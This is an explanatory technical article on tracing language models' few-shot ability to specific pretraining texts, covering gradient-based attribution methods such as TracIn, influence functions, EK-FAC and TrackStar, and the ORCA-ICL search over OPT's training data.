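# Tracing few-shot ability in language models to specific pretraining documents

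## What few-shot learning is and what tracing it to documents means

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples given in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's few-shot ability is how well it does this. In-context learning drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which could translate or answer questions when given a handful of solved examples, though nobody had trained it on prompts of that kind. Researchers have since tried to trace few-shot ability to its source by identifying which pieces of a model's training text made it better at using examples.

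*Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (Han, Simig and colleagues, 2023), a study of Meta's language model OPT, shows a few-shot prompt beside a piece of OPT's actual training text. The prompt sorts news by topic. It begins with a headline about Microsoft perhaps investing in OpenAI, labeled Tech, and one about the White House, labeled Politics. A third item begins "On Friday, Apple will introduce a new" and has a blank where the label should be. A model with few-shot ability fills in Tech. The training text, in which football fans argue over how much losing a running back named Charles hurt the Chiefs, contains no labels and no sorting task.

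Prompts generally differ from pretraining text, though one pair of texts is weak evidence of this because a web corpus also contains quizzes, glossaries and tables that look much more like a prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. A Wikipedia biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, whereas the prompt goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which almost never happens in ordinary prose. The prompt is therefore very improbable given the training data, yet the model continues it correctly. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, still call the conditions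 under which this ability emerges poorly understood.

### Pretraining, loss and gradients

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. For a whole text $w$ the loss adds up:

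$$L^{\text{PT}}(w) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $w_{<t}$ for everything before position $t$. Studies often score fixed-length windows of text rather than whole documents. Han and colleagues, for example, used windows of 2,048 tokens. "Pretraining instance" is therefore a safer term than "document", although much of the literature uses "document" loosely.

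The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. It gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a gradient is always specific to one checkpoint.

The same arithmetic works for a few-shot prompt. Take the loss on the answer alone, given the examples and the new input:

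$$L^{\text{ICL}}(x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid \text{examples}, x)$$

Anyone with OPT's weights can compute this quantity and its gradient, even though OPT was not trained to lower it. Most searches for supporting text start by comparing that gradient with the gradients of pretraining instances. Han and colleagues warn that, because they used the finished model, they may have missed text that helped an early checkpoint a great deal but does nothing for the last one.

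### Attribution as a counterfactual

"Attribution" has two easily confused meanings, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. In their example, a model is asked about the Moon's diameter and answers "3,475 kilometers". A source corroborates the answer if it supports what the answer says. An astronomy page can do this even if the model never read it, and it would equally corroborate the same answer from any other model. A source contributes to the answer if a model trained without it would have behaved differently. Reading the source can't establish this, because it depends on what would have happened in a different training run.

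Behaving differently can mean a change in the model's loss on the answer or a change in what the model asserts. Worledge and colleagues would count a text as contributive in the second sense if, without it, the model said only "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if the model gave its original answer converted to metres. Nearly all existing attribution methods measure the loss.

Only contribution is useful for tracing few-shot ability. An article that calls Apple a technology company corroborates the label Tech in the news prompt, but it may not have helped the model use the two headlines already labelled. The football argument may have helped more. Worledge and colleagues list as a drawback that attribution methods can flag texts unrelated to the content of the answer. When researchers are tracing an ability, such a match could be a real discovery or noise, and they can't determine which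 from the text alone.

We still need to specify the counterfactual, because there is more than one way to change the training data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish three. Let $f$ be a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a query (the prompt and answer whose origins a researcher wants to trace), and let $z$ be a training text.

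| Change to the data | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Remove $z$ and train again | $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$ |
| Give $z$ slightly more weight, $1+\varepsilon$ | $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ |
| Replace the data mixture $w$ with $w'$ | $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$ |

The most literal way to find out what a text did is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the text and measuring what changes. Two training runs differ a little even on identical data, because the order of the texts and the starting weights vary, so a proper answer averages over several runs. Nobody can do this one text at a time when there are millions of candidate texts and the model takes weeks to train.

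Estimating the effect of extra weight takes less computation than measuring the effect of removal, because influence functions, the formulas behind much of this research, estimate the derivative in the table without any retraining. This derivative is the slope of $f$ with respect to the text's weight. Removing a text amounts to setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1$, so if the model's response to weight were linear, removal would change $f$ by exactly minus the slope. The actual response isn't linear, so the slope can be a poor guide to the effect of removal. For example, if a model learns nearly all it can from a text at the ordinary weight, a little more weight changes almost nothing and the slope is near zero, yet leaving the text out could do real damage.

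Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions often match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks, although the two should agree well in simple models with a single best setting of the weights, such as regularised logistic regression. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give two reasons why the classical definition of influence fails for neural networks. The loss can be flat in some directions, which leaves no unique answer to how the weights would respond, and developers usually stop training well before the loss reaches a minimum. They instead ask how the weights would move if one text counted for more while a penalty held the model close to its present weights and outputs. This is a sensible question about a finished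 model, but the answer doesn't describe how training produced that model.

Replacing the mixture can also have a different effect from deleting a single text, because texts can be redundant. If a corpus holds a thousand similar recipe collections, deleting any one of them may not affect few-shot ability, but replacing them all with court records may. The group could therefore matter even if each text's individual score is tiny. Matlin and colleagues conclude that an estimate for one kind of change does not support claims about another. They also distinguish a text's past contribution from its future value, since a text that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it.

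### Two expectations about the supporting texts

Theories of in-context learning differ in which training texts they predict will matter. Han and colleagues drew two competing predictions from the earlier literature, and a search through the training data can test them.

On one view, the examples help the model locate something it already knows. Xie and colleagues suppose that each training document has a hidden concept behind it, such as "Wikipedia biography", and that a model must infer the concept to continue the document well. Given a prompt, it does the same, and its prediction averages over the concepts that might be in play:

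$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\, p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\, d(\text{concept})$$

Each example shifts the odds between concepts. If every example is half as likely under a rival concept as under the right one, eight examples multiply the odds against the rival by 256. The unnatural jumps between examples introduce errors, but Xie and colleagues proved that the model still identifies the right concept when each example provides more information than those errors remove. Their proof assumes an idealised model that fits its training data perfectly and documents generated by hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unseen states). Their experiments used a small synthetic corpus. The proof shows that locating a concept could be enough for few-shot learning, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 learns this way.

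In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones for six language models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance should have fallen sharply if the models were learning the task from the examples, but it fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. The researchers inferred that the models had largely learned the link between input and label during pretraining, and that the examples mainly show what kind of text and what set of answers to expect. They also report exceptions, including a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial phrases, and they tested only classification and multiple-choice tasks.

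Han and colleagues reasoned that, if this view is right, the texts that support few-shot ability should come from the same domain as the task, so film reviews would help a model judge film reviews and news would help it sort news. The inference is plausible but does not strictly follow. Min and colleagues also found that the format alone, an input followed by a label, provides much of the benefit, and text on any subject can have that format.

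The rival view is that the model copies patterns from its context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied a mechanism that does this, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head is a component that, at each position, draws information from earlier positions in the text. An induction head is an attention head that predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an earlier layer has already added to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" is marked as coming after "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head uses this record to locate "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. After "sat", the same process predicts "on". Because the rule works for any A and B, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated strings of random tokens, where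 memorised phrases are no help.

Literal copying alone would not classify headlines. The bolder part of their hypothesis is that induction heads also match by similarity, so A need only resemble something earlier in the text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found an induction head that handled lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65 per cent of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type. In the news prompt, a head like this would match Apple's headline to Microsoft's and carry over the label Tech. On this view, supporting texts can train this skill without having anything to do with the task's domain. The football argument, for example, names Charles three times, and a model that tracks who has been mentioned will predict such a text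 better.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning with an "ICL score", the loss on the 500th token of a context minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the extra context improves the model's predictions more. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the score dropped abruptly from between −0.15 and 0 nats to about −0.4. At a score of −0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. In small models without feed-forward layers, the researchers removed these heads and showed that they caused most of the effect. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time.

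The ICL score is a doubtful measure of few-shot ability. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In models above 1 billion, disabling induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, provided the function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the prompt is about, were left intact. Disabling function-vector heads hurt accuracy badly. The effects on the ICL score were broadly the reverse in all but the smallest models. However, many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, so learning to copy might still be a step towards few-shot ability.

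Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested that possibility by training a 1-billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. They excluded from the loss every token that a model could predict by matching an earlier pair of tokens, nearly a third of the data. The model was much worse than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Yet on 34 tasks that require an answer that doesn't appear in the examples, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model.

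That average hides a difference that matters for the news prompt, whose examples already include the right label. On the three tasks with whole sentences as inputs, the model trained without copying scored 9.4 per cent, while the ordinary model scored 39.2. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the right answer, the model trained without copying did better, scoring 18.1 per cent to the ordinary model's 4.7. Much of what looks like few-shot skill on such tasks may therefore be label copying, and Han and colleagues searched OPT's data using only classification tasks, with examples of every label in the prompt.

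## Scoring documents by comparing gradients

To search a pretraining corpus, researchers need a score that estimates how much each text helps the model with a query and that can be computed millions of times without retraining. Most scores compare the gradient of the loss on the query with the gradient of the loss on the text. They differ mainly in how they handle texts with very large gradients and in whether they account for weight changes that the rest of the corpus would undo.

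### The effect of one training step

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ takes one training step on a text $z$. The learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number, sets the size of the step, and the weights move against the gradient of the loss on $z$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

If the step is small, the loss on a query $q$ changes by roughly the gradient of that loss times the movement of the weights:

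$$L(q,\theta') - L(q,\theta) \approx \nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. A positive result means the step on $z$ lowers the query's loss, and a negative result means the step raises it. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) call texts with positive scores proponents and texts with negative scores opponents. The formula leaves out terms that shrink with the square of $\eta$. To check the effect of this omission, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each training step of a digit classifier with 240,000 weights and found a correlation of 0.978.

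It isn't obvious what two texts must have in common for their gradients to point the same way. A formula in Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, which describes a software library for attribution, helps here. Take the weight matrix of a single layer. Let $a_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$ of the training text, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the text's loss with respect to the layer's output there. With $a'_s$ and $g'_s$ for the same quantities in the query, the dot product of the two gradients equals

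$$\sum_t \sum_s (a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(g_t\cdot g'_s)$$

A pair of positions raises the score when the layer has similar inputs at both and similar changes to its output would lower the loss at both. The words don't have to match. The football argument in OPT's training data could score well against the news prompt if the model uses similar internal steps to retrieve an earlier name in the argument and an earlier label in the prompt.

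### Adding up the steps with TracIn

Garima and colleagues extended the one-step formula to the whole training run in a method called TracIn. In its ideal form, the score of a text $z$ is the sum of the falls in the query's loss each time training uses $z$. If every step uses one text, the scores of all the texts add up to exactly the total fall in the query's loss over training, because each step begins where the previous one ended.

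This is impractical for a language model. Researchers would have to choose the query before training began or replay every step afterwards. Real training steps also use a batch of many texts at once, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, calls the one-text-per-step assumption unrealistic. Garima and colleagues credit each text in a batch of $b$ with $1/b$ of its own dot product. They then replace the full sequence of steps with a handful of saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$:

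$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

The formula assumes that the model trains on each text once between consecutive checkpoints. Language models often see a text only once or twice in a whole run, so the sum counts training steps that never happened. Garima and colleagues avoid this problem with another interpretation, in which the score estimates the effect $z$ would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, a text can have a score even if it was never in the training data, so a high score alone doesn't show that the text shaped the model.

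The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Late in training the loss has flattened and the gradients are tiny, so late checkpoints add little, and Garima and colleagues warn that using the final model alone could give noisy scores. For their digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. They also trained an image classifier on data with some deliberately wrong labels and used TracIn to find the errors. TracIn found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists the reliance on selected checkpoints as a weakness of the method. This weakness is especially relevant to few-shot ability because the abrupt improvement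 in the ICL score that Olsson and colleagues observed came very early in training.

TracIn placed more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of its ranking, against less than 50 per cent for two rival methods, one of which was an influence function restricted to the model's last layer. But this test scored each image's influence on its own loss. A method can be good at finding unusual examples this way and still be poor at finding texts that teach a skill.

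The plain dot product also assumes that each training step uses the raw gradient, but developers mostly train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which first divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Garima and colleagues note that the formula should change to match the optimiser, and several later methods make this correction.

### Influence functions

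A one-step score doesn't account for later training. If a text moves a weight that matters to thousands of other texts, further training will move it most of the way back. Influence functions account for this by comparing the end points of training instead of single steps. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into machine learning from robust statistics.

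Let $J(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $N$ training texts, and suppose training has found its minimum, $\theta^*$. Now add a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ on the text $z$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. The gradient is zero at the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$:

$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The first term becomes $H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The second term becomes $\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

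$$\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

and the chain rule turns this into an effect on the query:

$$\frac{dL(q,\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Each text already has a weight of $1/N$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/N$. Researchers often drop the minus sign in front of the formula so that helpful texts get high scores, as in the examples below.

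The result is the earlier dot product with $H^{-1}$ in the middle. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. In a direction of high curvature, a small movement of the weights greatly raises the loss on the other texts, so the formula divides the text's effect in that direction by a large number. The effect remains in directions of low curvature, where the same movement barely raises that loss.

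Koh and Liang illustrated the Hessian's effect with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training image of a 7 seems to help the model recognise a test 7, and every 1 seems to hurt. When the Hessian is included, many of the training 7s turn out to hurt too.

Building and inverting $H$ for a model with $p$ weights takes on the order of $Np^2 + p^3$ operations, which is impractical for large models. The OPT model that Han and colleagues studied has 6.7 billion weights, so its Hessian would have about $4.5\times10^{19}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$ iteratively, once for each query. Scoring a text then takes only its gradient and a dot product. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* explains that the iterative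 procedure can need thousands of rounds, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the Hessian is invertible. None of these assumptions holds for large language models. If the loss is flat in some direction, the curvature there is zero and the formula divides by zero. If training stopped early, the gradient of $J$ isn't zero and the first equation of the derivation fails. The curvature may also be negative in some directions, and dividing by it would make a helpful change look harmful.

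Bae and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replaced the training objective with one for which the model's present weights $\theta^s$ are a minimum by construction. Its solution, as a function of $\varepsilon$, is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

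Here $h(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's output on training input $x_i$. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the new output is from the old one. It is zero when they agree, so in effect the model's own predictions replace the true next tokens as the training targets. The middle term gives $z$ its extra weight. The last term penalises changes to the weights, and the damping $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

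When $\varepsilon$ is zero, leaving the model unchanged is optimal. Repeating the derivation from that point gives the same formula, with $H$ replaced by $G + \lambda I$. The matrix $G$ is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. For the usual language-modelling loss, $G$ has no negative curvature, so adding $\lambda$ makes the curvature positive in every direction and the inverse always exists. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped formula is therefore the exact influence for the PBRF, not a poor approximation to the classical quantity.

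Bae and colleagues checked this by deleting random images, one at a time, from the training sets of several image classifiers. For a small network, the influence estimates correlated at −0.55 with retraining from scratch and at 0.98 with the PBRF. For a larger network, ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. In a two-layer language model, the largest source of disagreement with retraining was that the original training had stopped early. Retraining then changes the model partly by training it for longer, which is unrelated to the deleted text.

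So the formula is fairly accurate for small changes to a finished model. But Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits, which would include induction heads, because the PBRF keeps the model close to its final weights and predictions.

### EK-FAC

Replacing $H$ with $G$ makes the inverse well defined, but $G$ is just as large. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced EK-FAC to speed up training. Researchers fit it once for each model and reuse it for every query. Bayesian influence functions, a newer approach, avoid the inverse by sampling weights near the trained ones.

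1. They run the model on training texts and draw next tokens from the model's own predictions. They then compute the gradients for these sampled tokens. For a language model, each entry of $G$ is the average product of two weights' sampled gradients.
2. They treat the layers as independent and ignore every entry of $G$ that links weights in different layers. This leaves one block per layer.
3. They approximate each block with two much smaller matrices. At a single token, the gradient for a weight is the layer's input on one side of the weight times the loss gradient at the output on the other side. EK-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently, so one matrix can describe the inputs and another the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 2 million numbers instead of a trillion.
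4. They use the eigenvectors of the two small matrices to define a set of directions in the layer's weight space. The independence assumption implies a curvature for each direction, but they discard it and measure the average squared size of the sampled gradients along that direction. This is the "eigenvalue correction".
5. They express the query's gradient in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus the damping $\lambda$, and convert the result back to ordinary weights. A text's score is the dot product of this corrected query gradient with the text's own gradient.

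In a transformer, a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, and neighbouring tokens depend strongly on each other. Grosse and colleagues ignore this dependence in the third step but use the full summed gradients in the fourth, so the measured curvatures reflect some of it. In their test on a language model with 810 million weights, EK-FAC scores agreed with the PBRF better than plain dot products did, and about as well as scores from the much slower iterative method. This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the PBRF well, but not that the PBRF is the right target.

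Grosse and colleagues also count only the weights in the model's MLP layers, the feed-forward layers that process each token separately, and hold the attention weights fixed. They chose the MLP layers because these contain most of a transformer's weights and because earlier research had located factual knowledge there, and they accept that they probably miss some influence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, later found that MLP weights contribute proportionally more to influence estimates than attention weights do, but their benchmark was for tracing facts. Few-shot ability depends heavily on attention, since induction heads and function-vector heads are both attention heads, and a score limited to MLP weights leaves out any change a text makes to those heads.

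With EK-FAC, the query's side of the calculation takes little compute, but scoring still requires computing a gradient for every candidate text. Doing this for a whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining the model. As a shortcut, Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 texts that share the most distinctive words with the query. They caution that this hides cases where the model generalises between texts with little wording in common. It could defeat a search for the sources of few-shot ability, as the filter would probably discard the football argument before it was scored. Their alternative is to score a large unfiltered sample against many queries in a single pass, storing each query's gradient in compressed form.

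The software has improved since then. Liu and colleagues used four graphics processors to run several gradient-based methods on models of up to 110 billion weights. But their speed test covered only 512 short training sequences, so the size of the corpus remains a harder constraint than the size of the model.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. The query's gradient is $(1, 1)$, so lowering both weights would reduce the query's loss. Text A has the gradient $(10, 0)$, and text B has the same gradient as the query, $(1, 1)$.

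The dot product for A is $1\times10 + 1\times0 = 10$, and for B it is $1\times1 + 1\times1 = 2$. A wins because its gradient is long, even though it affects only one of the two weights. Cosine similarity removes this advantage by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$\cos(q,z) = \frac{\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)}{\lVert\nabla L(q)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert}$$

It measures how much the query's loss would fall if every text moved the weights by the same distance. B now scores 1, the maximum, and A scores $10/(10\sqrt2) \approx 0.71$.

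An influence function adjusts for curvature instead. Suppose the curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so changing the first weight would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus much more than changing the second by the same amount. The score divides each product by that weight's curvature. A gets $10/100 = 0.1$, and B gets $1/100 + 1/1 = 1.01$.

| Score | Text A, gradient (10, 0) | Text B, gradient (1, 1) | Higher |
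|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 10 | 2 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 1 | B |
| Curvature of 100 and 1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | B |

Cosine and curvature agree here for different reasons, and they can disagree on other texts. A third text, C, with the gradient $(0, 3)$ has the same cosine as A, 0.71, because it too affects only one weight. Its curvature score is 3, well above B's, because the loss has very little curvature along the second weight. If both weights had the same curvature, the influence function would rank texts as the dot product does.

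Damping can also change which text looks more influential. Researchers introduced it to make a matrix invertible, but it adds the same amount to every curvature and so makes them more alike. Grosse and colleagues set it to a tenth of a layer's average curvature, which would be about 5 here, and B still scores higher than A, 0.17 to 0.10. With damping above roughly 11, A scores higher again.

### Building a query for few-shot ability

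The query can be any text with a loss. To trace few-shot ability, Han and colleagues used the in-context loss $L^{\text{ICL}}$, which counts only the loss on the answer, not on the words of the examples. Grosse and colleagues similarly define their queries as the probability of a completion given a prompt.

The gradient for a single prompt would be a poor guide. With the news prompt, it would depend on Apple, on the word "Tech" and on the two headlines that happened to come first. Han and colleagues therefore sampled 500 inputs for each task, with the classes balanced. They gave each input its own random selection of solved examples, four per class and in random order, so a task with four classes has 16 examples in every prompt. They left out the written task instructions. The query's gradient is the gradient of the summed loss:

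$$g_{\text{task}} = \nabla_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L^{\text{ICL}}(x,y)$$

A pretraining instance $w$ then gets the score $\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L^{\text{PT}}(w),\, g_{\text{task}}\big)$. The search procedure, ORCA-ICL, computes this score repeatedly as it selects texts. The sum adds little computation because it gives a single vector, and each pretraining instance needs only one comparison with it.

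Adding up the gradients from many prompts strengthens what they share and weakens what is peculiar to each. Balancing the classes also helps, because a text that only makes "Tech" more likely lowers the loss on technology headlines but raises it on the others, so its effects partly cancel.

But prompts for the same task also share a layout, a small set of labels and the background knowledge they draw on, as well as the need to learn from examples. A text that teaches the model about current affairs could lower the loss on every news prompt without making the model better at using examples. The gradient combines these effects, so Han and colleagues also tested their selected texts on prompts with no examples.

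### TRAK and TrackStar

If the queries are fixed, researchers can score each text as they compute its gradient and then discard the gradient. To trace new queries later without another pass through the corpus, they have to store something for every text, but a full gradient has billions of entries. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. This projection roughly preserves dot products between gradients. TRAK then uses the short vectors to estimate a curvature matrix small enough to invert, and combines the results from several trained models.

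*TRAK* reports that accuracy rises and then falls as the short vectors get longer, perhaps because a little compression suppresses noise. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that heavy compression clearly distorts the ranking, while the method's other approximations introduce only mild errors.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined this idea with several corrections in a method called TrackStar. They used it to trace facts that a model with 8 billion weights had learned from a corpus of 365 million passages. A typical query was "Carleton College is located in the following country:", followed by the answer. For any text or query $z$, TrackStar computes

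$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and the score is the cosine between $G(\text{text})$ and $G(\text{query})$.

The calculation starts with the loss gradient for all the weights except the token embeddings, including the attention weights. Each entry is then divided by the square root of $V$, that weight's average squared gradient (also called its second moment), which the optimiser already tracks during training. Because this is done to both the text's gradient and the query's, their product is divided by $V$, just as the two-weight example divides by 100 and by 1. Chang and colleagues apply this correction before compressing the gradient because compression mixes many weights into each number, so they could no longer single out the weights with unusually large gradients.

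The random projection matrix $P$ reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which Chang and colleagues store once and reuse for every query. Even at this size, the vectors for the whole corpus take up 87 terabytes.

The matrix $R$ corrects for the curvature that remains after projection. Chang and colleagues first estimated it from the pretraining texts alone, but many of the top results then simply imitated the wording of the prompt. A passage full of sentences in the form "X is located in the following country" could score well for any question about a country, whatever the answer. They therefore mixed in a second matrix, estimated from the gradients of the task's own queries:

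$$R = \alpha R_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{train}}$$

Multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks the components that are large across the task's queries, including those the shared template produces, so the result depends more on the particular fact. Chang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the corpus, so that the task matrix would suppress roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 components.

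The last step scales every vector to unit length, which stops long or unusual passages with large gradients from appearing among the top results for every query. This step made a large difference in Chang and colleagues' tests. If $R$ has the curvatures 100 and 1 from the two-weight example and the other corrections are left out, text A scores 0.10, B scores 1 and C scores 0.995, so C loses the advantage its longer gradient gave it over B. Han and colleagues' cosine score also scales vectors to unit length, but without TrackStar's corrections for second moments and curvature.

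TrackStar's treatment of templates could make few-shot ability harder to trace. Researchers tracing a fact want the passages behind one particular answer, so whatever the queries have in common is a nuisance. Han and colleagues instead added up 500 prompts to bring out what the prompts shared, including the use of examples. A task matrix estimated from the same prompts might suppress that shared signal.

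Chang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to suppress is somewhat subjective, and note that the task matrix can come from any texts that represent the unwanted features. For few-shot ability, one candidate would be the same prompts with the solved examples removed. These keep the layout, labels and subject matter, but give the model nothing to learn from in context.

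## The search for supporting documents in OPT's pretraining data

Han and colleagues adapted their search of OPT's data from the method in *ORCA*, where Han and Tsvetkov (2022) looked for the pretraining text behind the zero-shot ability of BERT, a Google model from 2018. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. BERT learned to fill in words blanked out of a passage, so researchers can turn a classification task into a blank to fill. For instance, they can follow a film review with "It was" and a blank, then check whether BERT assigns a higher probability to "good" or "bad".

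Han and Tsvetkov used gradients to find a very small part of BERT's pretraining data that supported two tasks, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a smaller collection of books, and the search suggested that it relied heavily on BookCorpus. They also found passages where the blanked-out word was a synonym of one of the labels. These passages are relevant to the task because learning to guess a missing "wonderful" helps the model guess "good".

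To find pretraining text that helps a model use examples in its prompt, Han and colleagues replaced ORCA's zero-shot query with few-shot prompts and called the new version ORCA-ICL. They presented it at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2023 as a first step towards explaining in-context learning through individual pieces of real pretraining text. They searched the pretraining data of OPT-6.7B, which is small and old by 2026 standards, and their numbers apply only to that model.

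### The algorithm

ORCA-ICL applies the cosine score in rounds, comparing pretraining instances with the task gradient, the summed gradient of one task's few-shot prompts:

1. Start with OPT's finished weights, $\theta_0$, and compute the task gradient there.
2. Score every pretraining instance against the task gradient and keep the 400 with the highest cosine. Call this set $S_1$.
3. Train the original model on $S_1$ for a single pass, which gives slightly different weights, $\theta_1$.
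4. Compute the task gradient again, this time at $\theta_1$, and select another 400 instances, $S_2$.
5. Go back to $\theta_0$ and train for a single pass on $S_1$ and $S_2$ together, which gives $\theta_2$.
6. Continue in the same way for up to five rounds and return all the selected instances.

In round $i$ the selection is

$$S_i = \underset{w}{\text{top-400}}\;\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L^{\text{PT}}(w,\theta_0),\;\nabla_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} L^{\text{ICL}}(x,y,\theta_{i-1})\Big)$$

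After the first round, the task gradient comes from the partly trained model, while the gradients of the pretraining instances still come from $\theta_0$. This shortcut is reasonable because the training is so brief. Each round adds 25 updates of 16 instances each, for a total of 125 updates over five rounds.

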